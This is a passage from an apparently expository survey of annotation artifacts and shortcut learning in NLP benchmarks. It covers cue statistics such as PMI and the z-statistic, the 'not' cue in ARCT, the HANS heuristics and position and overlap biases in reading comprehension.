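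The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. They wrote 168 using MNLI's instructions and examples, and 148 using instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items pair sentences from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers checked the labels.

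| Words available to the model | *R*, MNLI-style items | *R*, items without known cues |
|---|---|---|
| All except nouns (eight models) | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs (seven models) | 42–59 | 62–74 |

When nouns were removed, every model retained more of its performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other items, which memorization cannot explain. When only nouns and verbs remained, every model retained less on the MNLI-style items. This ablation removes "not", "no" and "never", so the MNLI-style items lose the cues that had helped the models. On MNLI itself, the three models that had shown the cue effect also lost more performance on the items with hypothesis cues.

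Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the reversal to function words, but keeping only nouns and verbs also removes adjectives and adverbs. With those restored, Qwen's *R* on MNLI rose from 34 to 76, although articles, pronouns and prepositions were still missing. Negation could still explain the rise, since "not" and "never" count as adverbs, but other adverbs and adjectives could also have contributed. Removing only the negation words would better isolate their effect.

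The new items also have stronger cues than MNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style items correctly, compared with 54.3% of MNLI's own. This agrees with Proebsting and Poliak's finding that language models leave stronger cues than people do. Agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same few hundred items. If the items without known cues depend more on nouns for some other reason, every model would show the same gap. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that the two sets differ in other ways, including hypothesis length, and that a single volunteer checked most items. They also used only English data and one prompt per task, so different wording could change the exact percentages.

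### When prior knowledge replaces the evidence

A model can also answer correctly after an ablation because it learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence for each question. They altered the evidence but not the questions, and scored the models by AUC because models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was damaged. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to a random question whose answer is no.

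Without the evidence passages, five models retained 64–89% of their above-chance AUC on BioASQ. The same models retained only 26–51% on MNLI when they saw just the hypothesis. A simple classifier trained on BioASQ's questions did no better than the majority baseline, so the wording of the questions is unlikely to reveal the answers. The researchers also found no sign of memorization, so the models more likely relied on biomedical knowledge.

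Removing function words also lowered scores less on BioASQ than on MNLI. Given only the nouns and verbs of the evidence, the models kept 83–96% of their scores on BioASQ, compared with 38–47% on MNLI. Much of the BioASQ score would have remained without any evidence, so the researchers also measured how much of the evidence's contribution to the score remained. Four of the five models kept 51–73% of that contribution. The estimate for GPT-4o was too uncertain to interpret because the evidence had added so little to its score.

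## Measuring which words and features predict the answer

To identify the cues behind a hypothesis-only classifier's score, researchers count how often each word occurs with each label and compute a statistic from the counts. The choice of statistic affects which words look like the strongest cues.

### Conditional probability, mutual information and the z-statistic

Suppose that a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and that "nobody" occurs in 30 of them, 27 of which are contradictions. The simplest statistic, which Poliak and colleagues used, is the conditional probability of a label *l* given a word *w*:

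*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

For "nobody" and contradiction, this is 27/30, or 0.9. A word unrelated to the label would score about a third.

Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*, *l*) = ln [*p*(*w*, *l*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*l*))]

In the example, *p*(*w*, *l*) is 0.009, *p*(*w*) is 0.01 and *p*(*l*) is 1/3, so the PMI is ln 2.7, or about 0.99. The fraction inside the logarithm equals *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*), so PMI ranks words in the same order as conditional probability if the labels are equally common.

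Both statistics overrate rare words. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a conditional probability of 1 and a PMI of 1.10, which puts it above "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by smoothing, adding 100 to every count of a word with a label. Here, that lowers the PMI of the word that occurs once to 0.01, but it also lowers the PMI of "nobody" to 0.14, because 100 is large for such a small dataset. SNLI is almost 200 times larger, so smoothing lowers the PMI of its common words much less. Poliak and colleagues instead ignored words that occur fewer than five times and sorted the remaining cues by frequency.

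Gardner, Merrill and colleagues proposed a significance test in *Competency Problems*, which makes an arbitrary constant or cutoff unnecessary. Their z-statistic measures how many standard errors separate the observed share *p̂* from the share *p*₀ expected without any correlation, for a word that occurs *n* times:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

With *p*₀ = 1/3, "nobody" has a *z* of about 6.6, and the word that occurs once has a *z* of 1.4. Some of the 28,000 different words in SNLI will deviate from one third by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. A word then needs a *z* of about 5 to count as a cue, which "nobody" exceeds.

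A cue can have a high *z* and still add little to a model's accuracy. "Nobody" occurs in only 1% of the hypotheses, so a program that answers "contradiction" for those and guesses on the rest gains 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.333), or about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The table compares "nobody" with "is", which occurs in half of the hypotheses in this invented dataset and is only weakly associated with contradiction.

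| Word | Hypotheses with the word | Share that are contradictions | PMI | Smoothed PMI | *z* | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 30 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 6.6 | 0.6 points |
| a word that occurs once | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.02 points |
| "is" | 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 5.5 | 3.3 points |

"Is" has the lowest unsmoothed PMI but would help a model almost six times as much as "nobody".

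The z-statistic grows with the square root of *n*, so even weak associations can pass the test in a large dataset. In SNLI, a word that occurs 55,000 times would pass if it were just one percentage point more common with one label than expected, although that difference would add only about 0.1 points of accuracy. Gardner and colleagues use a model of writers' habits to explain why more data does not help. In the model, a writer discards a sentence with probability *r* if the word appears in it with an unusual label. The share of the favoured label is then 1/(2 − *r*) with two labels and 1/(3 − 2*r*) with three. By the three-label formula, a share of 0.9 for "nobody" corresponds to discarding 94% of the sentences in which it would appear with another label. Collecting more sentences from the same writers leaves the share at 0.9 and only makes it easier to detect. Consistent with this, far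 fewer words passed the test in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole training set.

### Words and sentence length in SNLI and MNLI

The words that Gururangan and colleagues found with smoothed PMI suggest how the workers wrote the hypotheses. In entailed hypotheses, "some", "at least" and "various" replace exact numbers, and "person" and "human" replace gendered words. Neutral hypotheses add adjectives such as "tall", "sad" and "popular", superlatives such as "first" and "favorite", and reasons that begin with "because". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and words such as "naked", which conflicts with any description of clothing. Some cues depend on the source of the premises. For example, "outdoors" is a cue for entailment in SNLI because many of its captions describe photos taken outside.

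Poliak and colleagues found "Nobody" in 52 SNLI hypotheses, all of them contradictions. The estimated probability of contradiction given the word is therefore 1, but with only 52 cases, the 95% interval extends down to 0.93. Proebsting and Poliak later found the word 592 times in 133,629 SNLI training pairs, with a probability of 0.93. The same caution applies to the word pair "nobody is", for which Román Jaimes reports a probability of exactly 1.

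Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Length is a weaker cue in MNLI, which Gururangan and colleagues attribute to its variety of genres.

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" suggests that many entailed hypotheses may be short because workers deleted words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis that adds no new words is therefore entailed about 96% of the time, but only 3% of all pairs have such a hypothesis, so this cue would add about 2 points to the accuracy of guessing. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot use it because it doesn't see the premise.

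Word counts also miss cues that don't depend on individual words. In FN+, for example, ungrammatical hypotheses tend to be false. Poliak and colleagues found few common words in that dataset with a high conditional probability, but their hypothesis-only model still beat the majority baseline.

Cues are far more concentrated in hypotheses written by language models than in those written by people. Proebsting and Poliak found "swimming" about 16,000 times in GPT-4's version of the SNLI training pairs, and the probability of contradiction given that word was 0.92. "Swimming in a pool" alone occurs more than 10,000 times. "Swimming" would therefore raise the accuracy of guessing by about 7 percentage points, whereas "sleeping", the most frequent strong cue for contradiction in SNLI, would raise it by less than one. A simple classifier that used only the ten most informative words scored over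 60% on each language model's data, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. Dataset makers now sometimes use the z-statistic to filter out such cues while they generate items, as in *FinNLI* (2025), for which two language models wrote hypotheses for premises from real financial texts.

### Whether models respond to the weaker cues

Most of the words with a high *z* in SNLI are only weak cues. The two strongest for "neutral" are "for" and "to", and the strongest for "entailment" is "there". To test whether models pick up such cues, Gardner and colleagues trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single-word inputs. They used each word once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, and averaged the probabilities ALBERT gave to the label.

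For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The high-*z* words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data, the difference was only 2.2 points.

ALBERT had evidently learned the correlations, but the test probably exaggerates their influence. A one-word input has no correct label, so the model can base its prediction only on that word. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the same word may affect its prediction differently in a full sentence.

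### The word "not" in an argument task

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) is one of the few benchmarks for which researchers counted the cues, removed them and measured how much of a model's score remained. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The wrong warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

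The argument reasoning comprehension task looked hard at first. The paper that introduced it, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), reports that a language model scored at chance on the test set and concludes that looking at words and phrases is not enough to solve the task. Guessing gives 50%, and only one system in a later competition scored above 60%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao then found that BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below people without training in the task. Niven and Kao were suspicious of this result because the items require knowledge that BERT had not been given, such as how redirects relate to monopolies.

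ARCT has no fixed labels, only a right and a wrong warrant, so Niven and Kao defined their own statistics. The applicability α of a word is the number of items in which it occurs in one warrant but not in the other. Its productivity π is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct, and its coverage ξ is their share of all *n* items:

π = (applicable items where the warrant with the word is correct) / α

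ξ = α / *n*

A word is useful if its productivity π exceeds 0.5. A program that always picks the warrant containing the word, and guesses when the word does not distinguish the two warrants, gains ξ × (π − 0.5) over chance. The strongest single-word cue was "not".

| Part of ARCT | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 9.9 points |
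| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 5.3 points |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.5 points |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.0 points |

"Not" is a strong cue in the training data but almost useless on the test set, so it cannot explain BERT's 77% accuracy by itself. Niven and Kao describe it as one of many cues, along with "is", "do", "are" and word pairs such as "will not". On the items that were easy for BERT, BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

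Niven and Kao next trained BERT on incomplete items. Its best run scored 71% with only the warrants, 75% with the reason added and 73% with the claim added. They added the gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues account for all of the 77%. This sum is not convincing, because it combines the best results of separate sets of runs. The median was 67.5% with only the warrants and fell to 57.4% with the reason added.

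Their balanced test set gives much better evidence. Because the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, they could copy each item, negate the claim and swap the correct answer. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is correct in one version of the item and wrong in the other, so a model that ignores the claim scores exactly 50%.

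BERT, still trained on the original claims, had a median score of 50.5% and a best score of 53.3% on the balanced set. If it had kept its usual 71% on the original items and guessed on the negated copies, it would have scored about 61%. The lower score suggests that BERT mostly picked the same warrant whatever the claim was, although Niven and Kao do not report scores for the original and negated items separately.

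Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This is fair for a BERT model trained on ARCT's 1,210 training items, where cues in the warrants were often enough to pick the answer, but it leaves open whether BERT could learn the task from better data. BERT did beat chance when negated copies were added to the training data, but they attribute this to new cues that combine the claim and the warrant.

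### The dispute over which correlations are spurious

The cues in ARCT are clearly spurious, because negating the claim makes the same warrant wrong. Most words with a high *z* are harder to judge. Gardner and colleagues take the strict view that all single-word correlations are spurious. Their example is "amazing", which usually signals a positive film review. They attribute this correlation to how people happen to write reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, and does not judge a review by that word alone. A test of understanding should therefore include enough of these other uses to make the word uninformative.

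Eisenstein replied that this treats very different correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Some reviewers might also dislike pizza, but few would use "amazing" as a criticism. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

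Eisenstein's toy grammar also shows that a dataset without single-word correlations would be unnatural. In the grammar, positive reviews contain "was great" or "wasn't disappointing", and negative reviews contain "was disappointing" or "wasn't great". For none of these words to predict the sentiment, reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" exactly as often as "was great". Even then, changing any one of the words would reverse the meaning. Real text almost never meets this condition, so a high *z* is a reason to examine a word rather than proof that the correlation is harmful.

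Checking whether changing a word changes the label also leaves some cases unresolved. By this standard, negation is as legitimate a signal as "great", even though its correlation with contradiction was one of the findings that started the debate. Eisenstein notes that objecting to negation in particular requires a further argument. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that have no effect on the label from features that affect it without determining it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Negation in NLI would be an example of the second kind.

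Schwartz and Stanovsky accept for the sake of argument that single-word correlations are spurious, and show that removing them is not enough. Their example is a training set with four reviews:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four word pairs and learn that "very good" is positive, and it will then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well, for example by adding a "very good" that is negative, would leave nothing in the data that indicates the sentiment, so no model could learn it. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would make any dataset unlearnable. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful intermediate level of balancing exists.

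Some experimental evidence supports the first half of this argument. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reports that models stayed biased after reweighting removed most of the correlations between words and labels, and that correlations between word pairs and labels had become stronger.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that complete balancing would remove knowledge that readers need. When they wrote in 2022, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, unless the context was the year 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. A dataset in which every answer was equally likely could not teach a model this default. But defaults can also mislead. The sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" does not reveal whether the writer liked the film, but a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews classified it as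 positive with 99.99% confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have models decline to answer or ask for more information in such cases. They also do not want models to use social stereotypes as defaults, and they concede that partial balancing often helps models generalize.

The objection about defaults applies more to training data than to test data. Gardner and colleagues want balanced data for testing and "presumably" for training. A model can learn from ordinary text that people like presents and still be tested on examples where that assumption is not enough. For example, the balanced version of ARCT made the test informative without changing the training data.

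### Answer options, answer position and word overlap

Span answers in reading comprehension have no fixed labels to correlate with words. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can create such labels by treating each option as a separate item labeled "right" or "wrong". *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) does this and applies the z-statistic to the words in the options.

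*ToMATO* (2025) introduces a benchmark about what the characters in a conversation think and feel, and uses the same method to compare it with three others. In ToMATO, 1.16% of words had a *z* beyond ±1.96, compared with 3.34%, 4.49% and 6.04% in the others. The paper concludes that ToMATO has the fewest spurious correlations. However, about 5% of common words would fall beyond ±1.96 by chance, and very rare words cannot reach it at all, so the differences may partly reflect how often words recur in each benchmark.

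For span answers, researchers measure coarser features, such as where in the passage the answer is. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, found that 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers (32%) were in the first sentence of the passage, with a similar share in the development set. They then trained BERT on only those questions, so that the answer was always in the first sentence, and measured its F1 on the development set.

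| Training data | All questions | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions with the answer in the first sentence | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| All of SQuAD | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.6 |

BERT scored 85.1 when trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions, so a shortage of data does not explain the low score of 37.5. When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the biased training passages, BERT's score recovered to 81.9, so it had learned to pick answers by their position near the beginning of the passage rather than by some other property.

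BERT will therefore use the answer's position if position always predicts the answer. But the model trained on all of SQuAD was equally accurate wherever the answer appeared in the passage, so there is no sign that position inflates its ordinary score.

Word overlap between question and passage seems to matter more. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021) measures it as the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage:

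overlap = |*Q* ∩ *C*| / |*Q*|

Here *Q* is the set of words in the question and *C* the set in the passage. If a question has eight different words and six of them are in the passage, the overlap is 0.75. BERT scored lower on SQuAD questions with low overlap. Sugawara and colleagues compared the question with individual sentences instead, and checked whether the answer was in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. This was true of a high proportion of questions in most of the datasets they studied. On most of the datasets with span answers, their baseline models did better on these questions than on the rest.

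A related measure is the answer's position relative to the passage words that also appear in the question. *Look to the Right* (2022) examines whether the answer comes before or after these words, since a model could learn to choose answers from one side of them.

A model may score lower on low-overlap questions because it relies on matching words, or because these questions are harder even for a careful reader, who must recognize that different words mean the same thing. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) describes a way to separate the two explanations. Annotators took low-overlap questions from SQuAD 2.0 and rewrote them with words from the passage, keeping the meaning, until more than 85% of the content words overlapped. They rewrote unanswerable questions the same way, because high overlap tends to make a model that relies on matching words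 give an answer when it should give none. As the title indicates, larger models and models trained for longer cope better with such changes in wording.

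## Probes built against a named heuristic

A probe against a heuristic can often show whether a model relies on a shortcut or simply finds some items harder. The method has four steps:

1. State a rule that a model might have learned, such as "answer entailment if the premise contains every word of the hypothesis".
2. Check that the training data reward the rule, by counting the items it gets right and wrong.
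3. Write new items on which the rule gives the wrong answer, and similar ones on which it gives the right answer.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on the two sets.

Suppose that a model follows the rule on a share *h* of the items and answers the rest correctly with probability *c*. Its accuracy is then

*a*₁ = *h* + (1 − *h*)*c* where the rule is right, and

*a*₂ = (1 − *h*)*c* where the rule is wrong,

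so *a*₁ − *a*₂ = *h*. Difficult wording lowers *c* and with it both accuracies, but reliance on the rule opens a gap between them. The calculation assumes that the two sets are otherwise equally hard.

### Three heuristics about sentence structure

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the best-known probe, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to test models trained on MNLI. The table lists the three heuristics HANS targets. Each one after the first is a special case of the one above it. The last two columns give the number of MNLI training pairs to which each heuristic applies.

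| Heuristic: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is… | Example where this is wrong | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken sequence of words from the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
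| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap rule is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs it covers, and the other two rules are right for about 95% of theirs. The 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule put little pressure on a model to drop it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care", so a model could keep the overlap rule and add a separate one for negation.

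McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template is "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", paired with "The [second noun] [verb]". Software filled each template in 1,000 ways, producing 30,000 items. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine freely, so that a doctor visiting a lawyer is as plausible as a lawyer visiting a doctor, and a model can't succeed by judging plausibility. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the item requires. HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", and a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as "non-entailment".

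"Right for the Wrong Reasons" uses HANS, on which chance accuracy is 50%, to test four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and BERT was among the best models of the time.

| Model | MNLI | Rule right: overlap | Rule right: subsequence | Rule right: constituent | Rule wrong: overlap | Rule wrong: subsequence | Rule wrong: constituent |
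|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

By the formula above, BERT followed the lexical overlap rule on about 79% of the items and the subsequence rule on about 95%. Ninety-five Mechanical Turk workers, by contrast, were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and the others (77%). Their 76% average was well below the 92% that similar workers had reached on MNLI, while three linguists averaged 97%. HANS is therefore hard for untrained readers, but difficulty alone does not explain why the models nearly always answered "entailment".

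Part of the gap could still have another cause. Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from its premise, so the lexical overlap rule applies to every item. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence about actors and senators would get the same scores as one that follows the rule. Similar template sentences with little overlap would distinguish the two.

### Missing grammar or a learned rule

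A model may also fail on HANS because it cannot represent the grammar involved. This is certain for DA, which ignores word order and so receives the same input for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". It is less likely for BERT. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least some ability to tell subjects from objects. They conclude that MNLI had not taught BERT how to use this information for inference.

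They tested this explanation by adding 30,000 new items built from the HANS templates to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS and ESIM at least 99%, while DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap items right. ESIM, too, could therefore learn to use word order, although it had scored close to zero before the new items were added.

A perfect score could just mean that BERT had memorized the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each time leaving 6 of the 30 templates out of the added data and testing on those. The table shows BERT's accuracy on some of the omitted templates.

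| Template left out | Correct answer | Trained on MNLI alone | Trained with the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | Not entailed | 0 | 100 |
| "Unless the senators ran, …" / "The senators ran" | Not entailed | 50 | 100 |
| "Because the banker ran, …" / "The banker ran" | Entailed | 100 | 3 |
| Passive premise, roles kept | Entailed | 100 | 0 |
| Passive premise, roles reversed | Not entailed | 0 | 0 |

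BERT learned from the other templates that swapping subject and object matters. But it also learned to treat the clause after "because" like the clause after "unless", and it gave every passive premise the label that passives had in its training data. It had evidently replaced one heuristic with several narrower ones. On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

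The added items left BERT's accuracy on MNLI almost unchanged (84.1% before, 84.4% after). This is evidence against McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that high scores on NLI test sets may come from invalid heuristics, at least for the three they tested. If the overlap rule had been raising BERT's MNLI accuracy by many points, discouraging it should have lowered that accuracy. It did not, because the rule applies to few pairs. Only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.6%) have a hypothesis made entirely of premise words. If the test data are similar, using the rule on those pairs instead of guessing adds about 0.3 points. HANS is therefore good evidence that BERT used the heuristic, but not that the heuristic inflated its MNLI score. A looser version, which responds to high but incomplete overlap, would cover more pairs and could have a larger effect.

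### One hundred copies of the same model

A single training run can be misleading about what a type of model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training items and the random starting values of the small classifier on top.

On MNLI, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of them agreed on 93% of the labels on average. On HANS items where the lexical overlap rule is wrong, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The next table compares the 100 copies with the single BERT from the original HANS study on some templates where a heuristic fails.

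| Template | Original run | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0 | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 25 | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 39 | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive premise, roles reversed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
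| "The managers near the scientist shouted" / "The scientist shouted" | 6 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| "Unless the senators ran, …" / "The senators ran" | 50 | 14 | 41 | 70 |
| "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" / "The athletes saw the author" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The original finding of 0% for swapped subjects and objects was partly due to chance, since the average copy got 19% right and one got 66%. The failures on passives and on "or" are much more reliable, because no copy exceeded 4% on either. McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many points where training can end that fit MNLI equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that fits this account, in which copies that followed the heuristic and copies that did not lay in separate regions of low training error.

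These differences would not have shown up in an ordinary MNLI score. They also make comparisons between single runs unreliable. The standard deviation across copies was 12 points on the overlap items, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by 20 points by chance, and sometimes by more than 30. This is a serious problem for the many studies that use HANS to judge whether a change in training has made a model rely less on heuristics. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT three times with each of several methods. Ordinary training gave 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap items, and two related methods for reducing reliance on cues gave 54.3% and 55.5%, with standard deviations of about 19 points. Both methods probably helped, but three runs of each are too few to show which is better.

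### HANS scores of newer models

Recent HANS results seem to come mostly from small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, scored 52.3% when prompted with worked examples. Its accuracy rose to 54.9% when the researchers amplified several attention heads (parts of the network that carry information between words) that help it track grammatical dependencies.

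A total score like this does not show whether Gemma used a heuristic. Half of the HANS examples are entailed, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, and so does one that guesses at random. The evidence is the difference in accuracy between the entailed and non-entailed halves, which the total leaves out. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to test Llama-2-7B after training on MNLI, and takes poor performance as a sign that the model is likely using the heuristics. That inference also requires the errors to fall mainly on the non-entailed half.

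### Training data that reward a shortcut

For reading comprehension, researchers often deliberately build training data in which a heuristic works. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, every training answer was in the first sentence, and all three models tested learned to pick answers from that sentence. On questions whose answer was in a later sentence, BiDAF scored 4.3 F1, BERT 12.1 and XLNet 16.8. XLNet encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute positions, which seems to have helped only a little.

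Such experiments show what a model can learn, but not what it learned from the original dataset. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined how common a shortcut has to be before models depend on it, using two versions of several thousand SQuAD items, one with a shortcut and one without. In the first dataset, the shortcut was to match the question word to a type of answer. For a "who" question, the shortcut version of the passage mentioned only one person, while the other version mentioned at least two. In the second dataset, the shortcut was to find a sentence that repeated the question's words. Without the shortcut, a model had to recognize a paraphrase, produced by machine-translating text into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

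BiDAF reached 69 F1 on the harder questions of the first dataset when no training item had a shortcut, and 55 when 90% did. Its score on the shortcut questions changed little. BERT showed the same trend. Lai and colleagues conclude that a high share of shortcut questions keeps models from learning to recognize paraphrases.

The experiment does not quite establish this, because the training set apparently stayed the same size. At 90% shortcuts, only about 630 of its 6,306 questions still required recognizing a paraphrase, and a model might do worse because it had seen fewer of them. Training on those 630 questions alone would show whether adding the shortcut questions makes the model worse.

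Lai and colleagues give more direct evidence that shortcuts are easier to learn. BERT needed 250 training steps to reach 90 F1 on the shortcut version of the first dataset and 350 on the harder version. When they limited how many units BERT could use in its last layer, it needed 96 to reach 91 F1 on the shortcut questions and 384 on the others. When trained on a mix of both kinds of question, BERT and BiDAF both improved first on the shortcut questions. If most of the data have shortcuts, a model that has learned them makes few errors, which leaves little training signal for learning anything better.

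### Which shortcut a model prefers

Several shortcuts often lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one a model used. To find out, *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that three shortcuts could all solve: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and picking the only name or date of the right type. It then tested the models on questions that just one of the three could solve.

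On SQuAD and on Natural Questions, another dataset with span answers, both models did best on examples where only the first-sentence shortcut worked. They also did better where one of the other two shortcuts worked than where none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts. On two multiple-choice datasets, the models could choose either the option containing a word correlated with right answers ("and" in RACE) or the option with the most word overlap. They used overlap first but relied more on the word by the end of training. The researchers suggest that a model needs hundreds of training steps to detect a correlation peculiar to one dataset but may recognize repeated words from the start.

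They also varied the share of BERT's training items on which a shortcut fails, to find the share at which BERT did equally well with and without the shortcut.

| Shortcut | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| Answer in the first sentence | 70% |
| Option contains the correlated word | 80% |
| Option with the most word overlap | 90% |
| Sentence most similar to the question | Gap remained at almost every share |
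| Only entity of the right type | Gap remained at almost every share |

The first row may explain why the BERT that Ko and colleagues trained on all of SQuAD showed no sign of position bias. About 68% of SQuAD's training answers lie outside the first sentence, just under the 70% needed.

The last two rows are harder to interpret because a question that shares few words with the passage, or whose passage contains several names of the right type, may be harder for any reader. A model that used no shortcut would then also score lower on it, and no mixture of training data would close the gap. The gap therefore may not support the researchers' inference that adding counterexamples is not enough to stop models from learning these shortcuts.

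### Hypotheses that are true whatever the premise

Language models that answer from a prompt can pick up heuristics from their general training on text, even if they haven't learned a benchmark's cues. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested two of these heuristics on LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. The first is to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is a known fact, and the second is to give that answer if the premise's wording is rarer than the hypothesis's. The second often works on ordinary text because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as "sprint" entails "run" but not the reverse.

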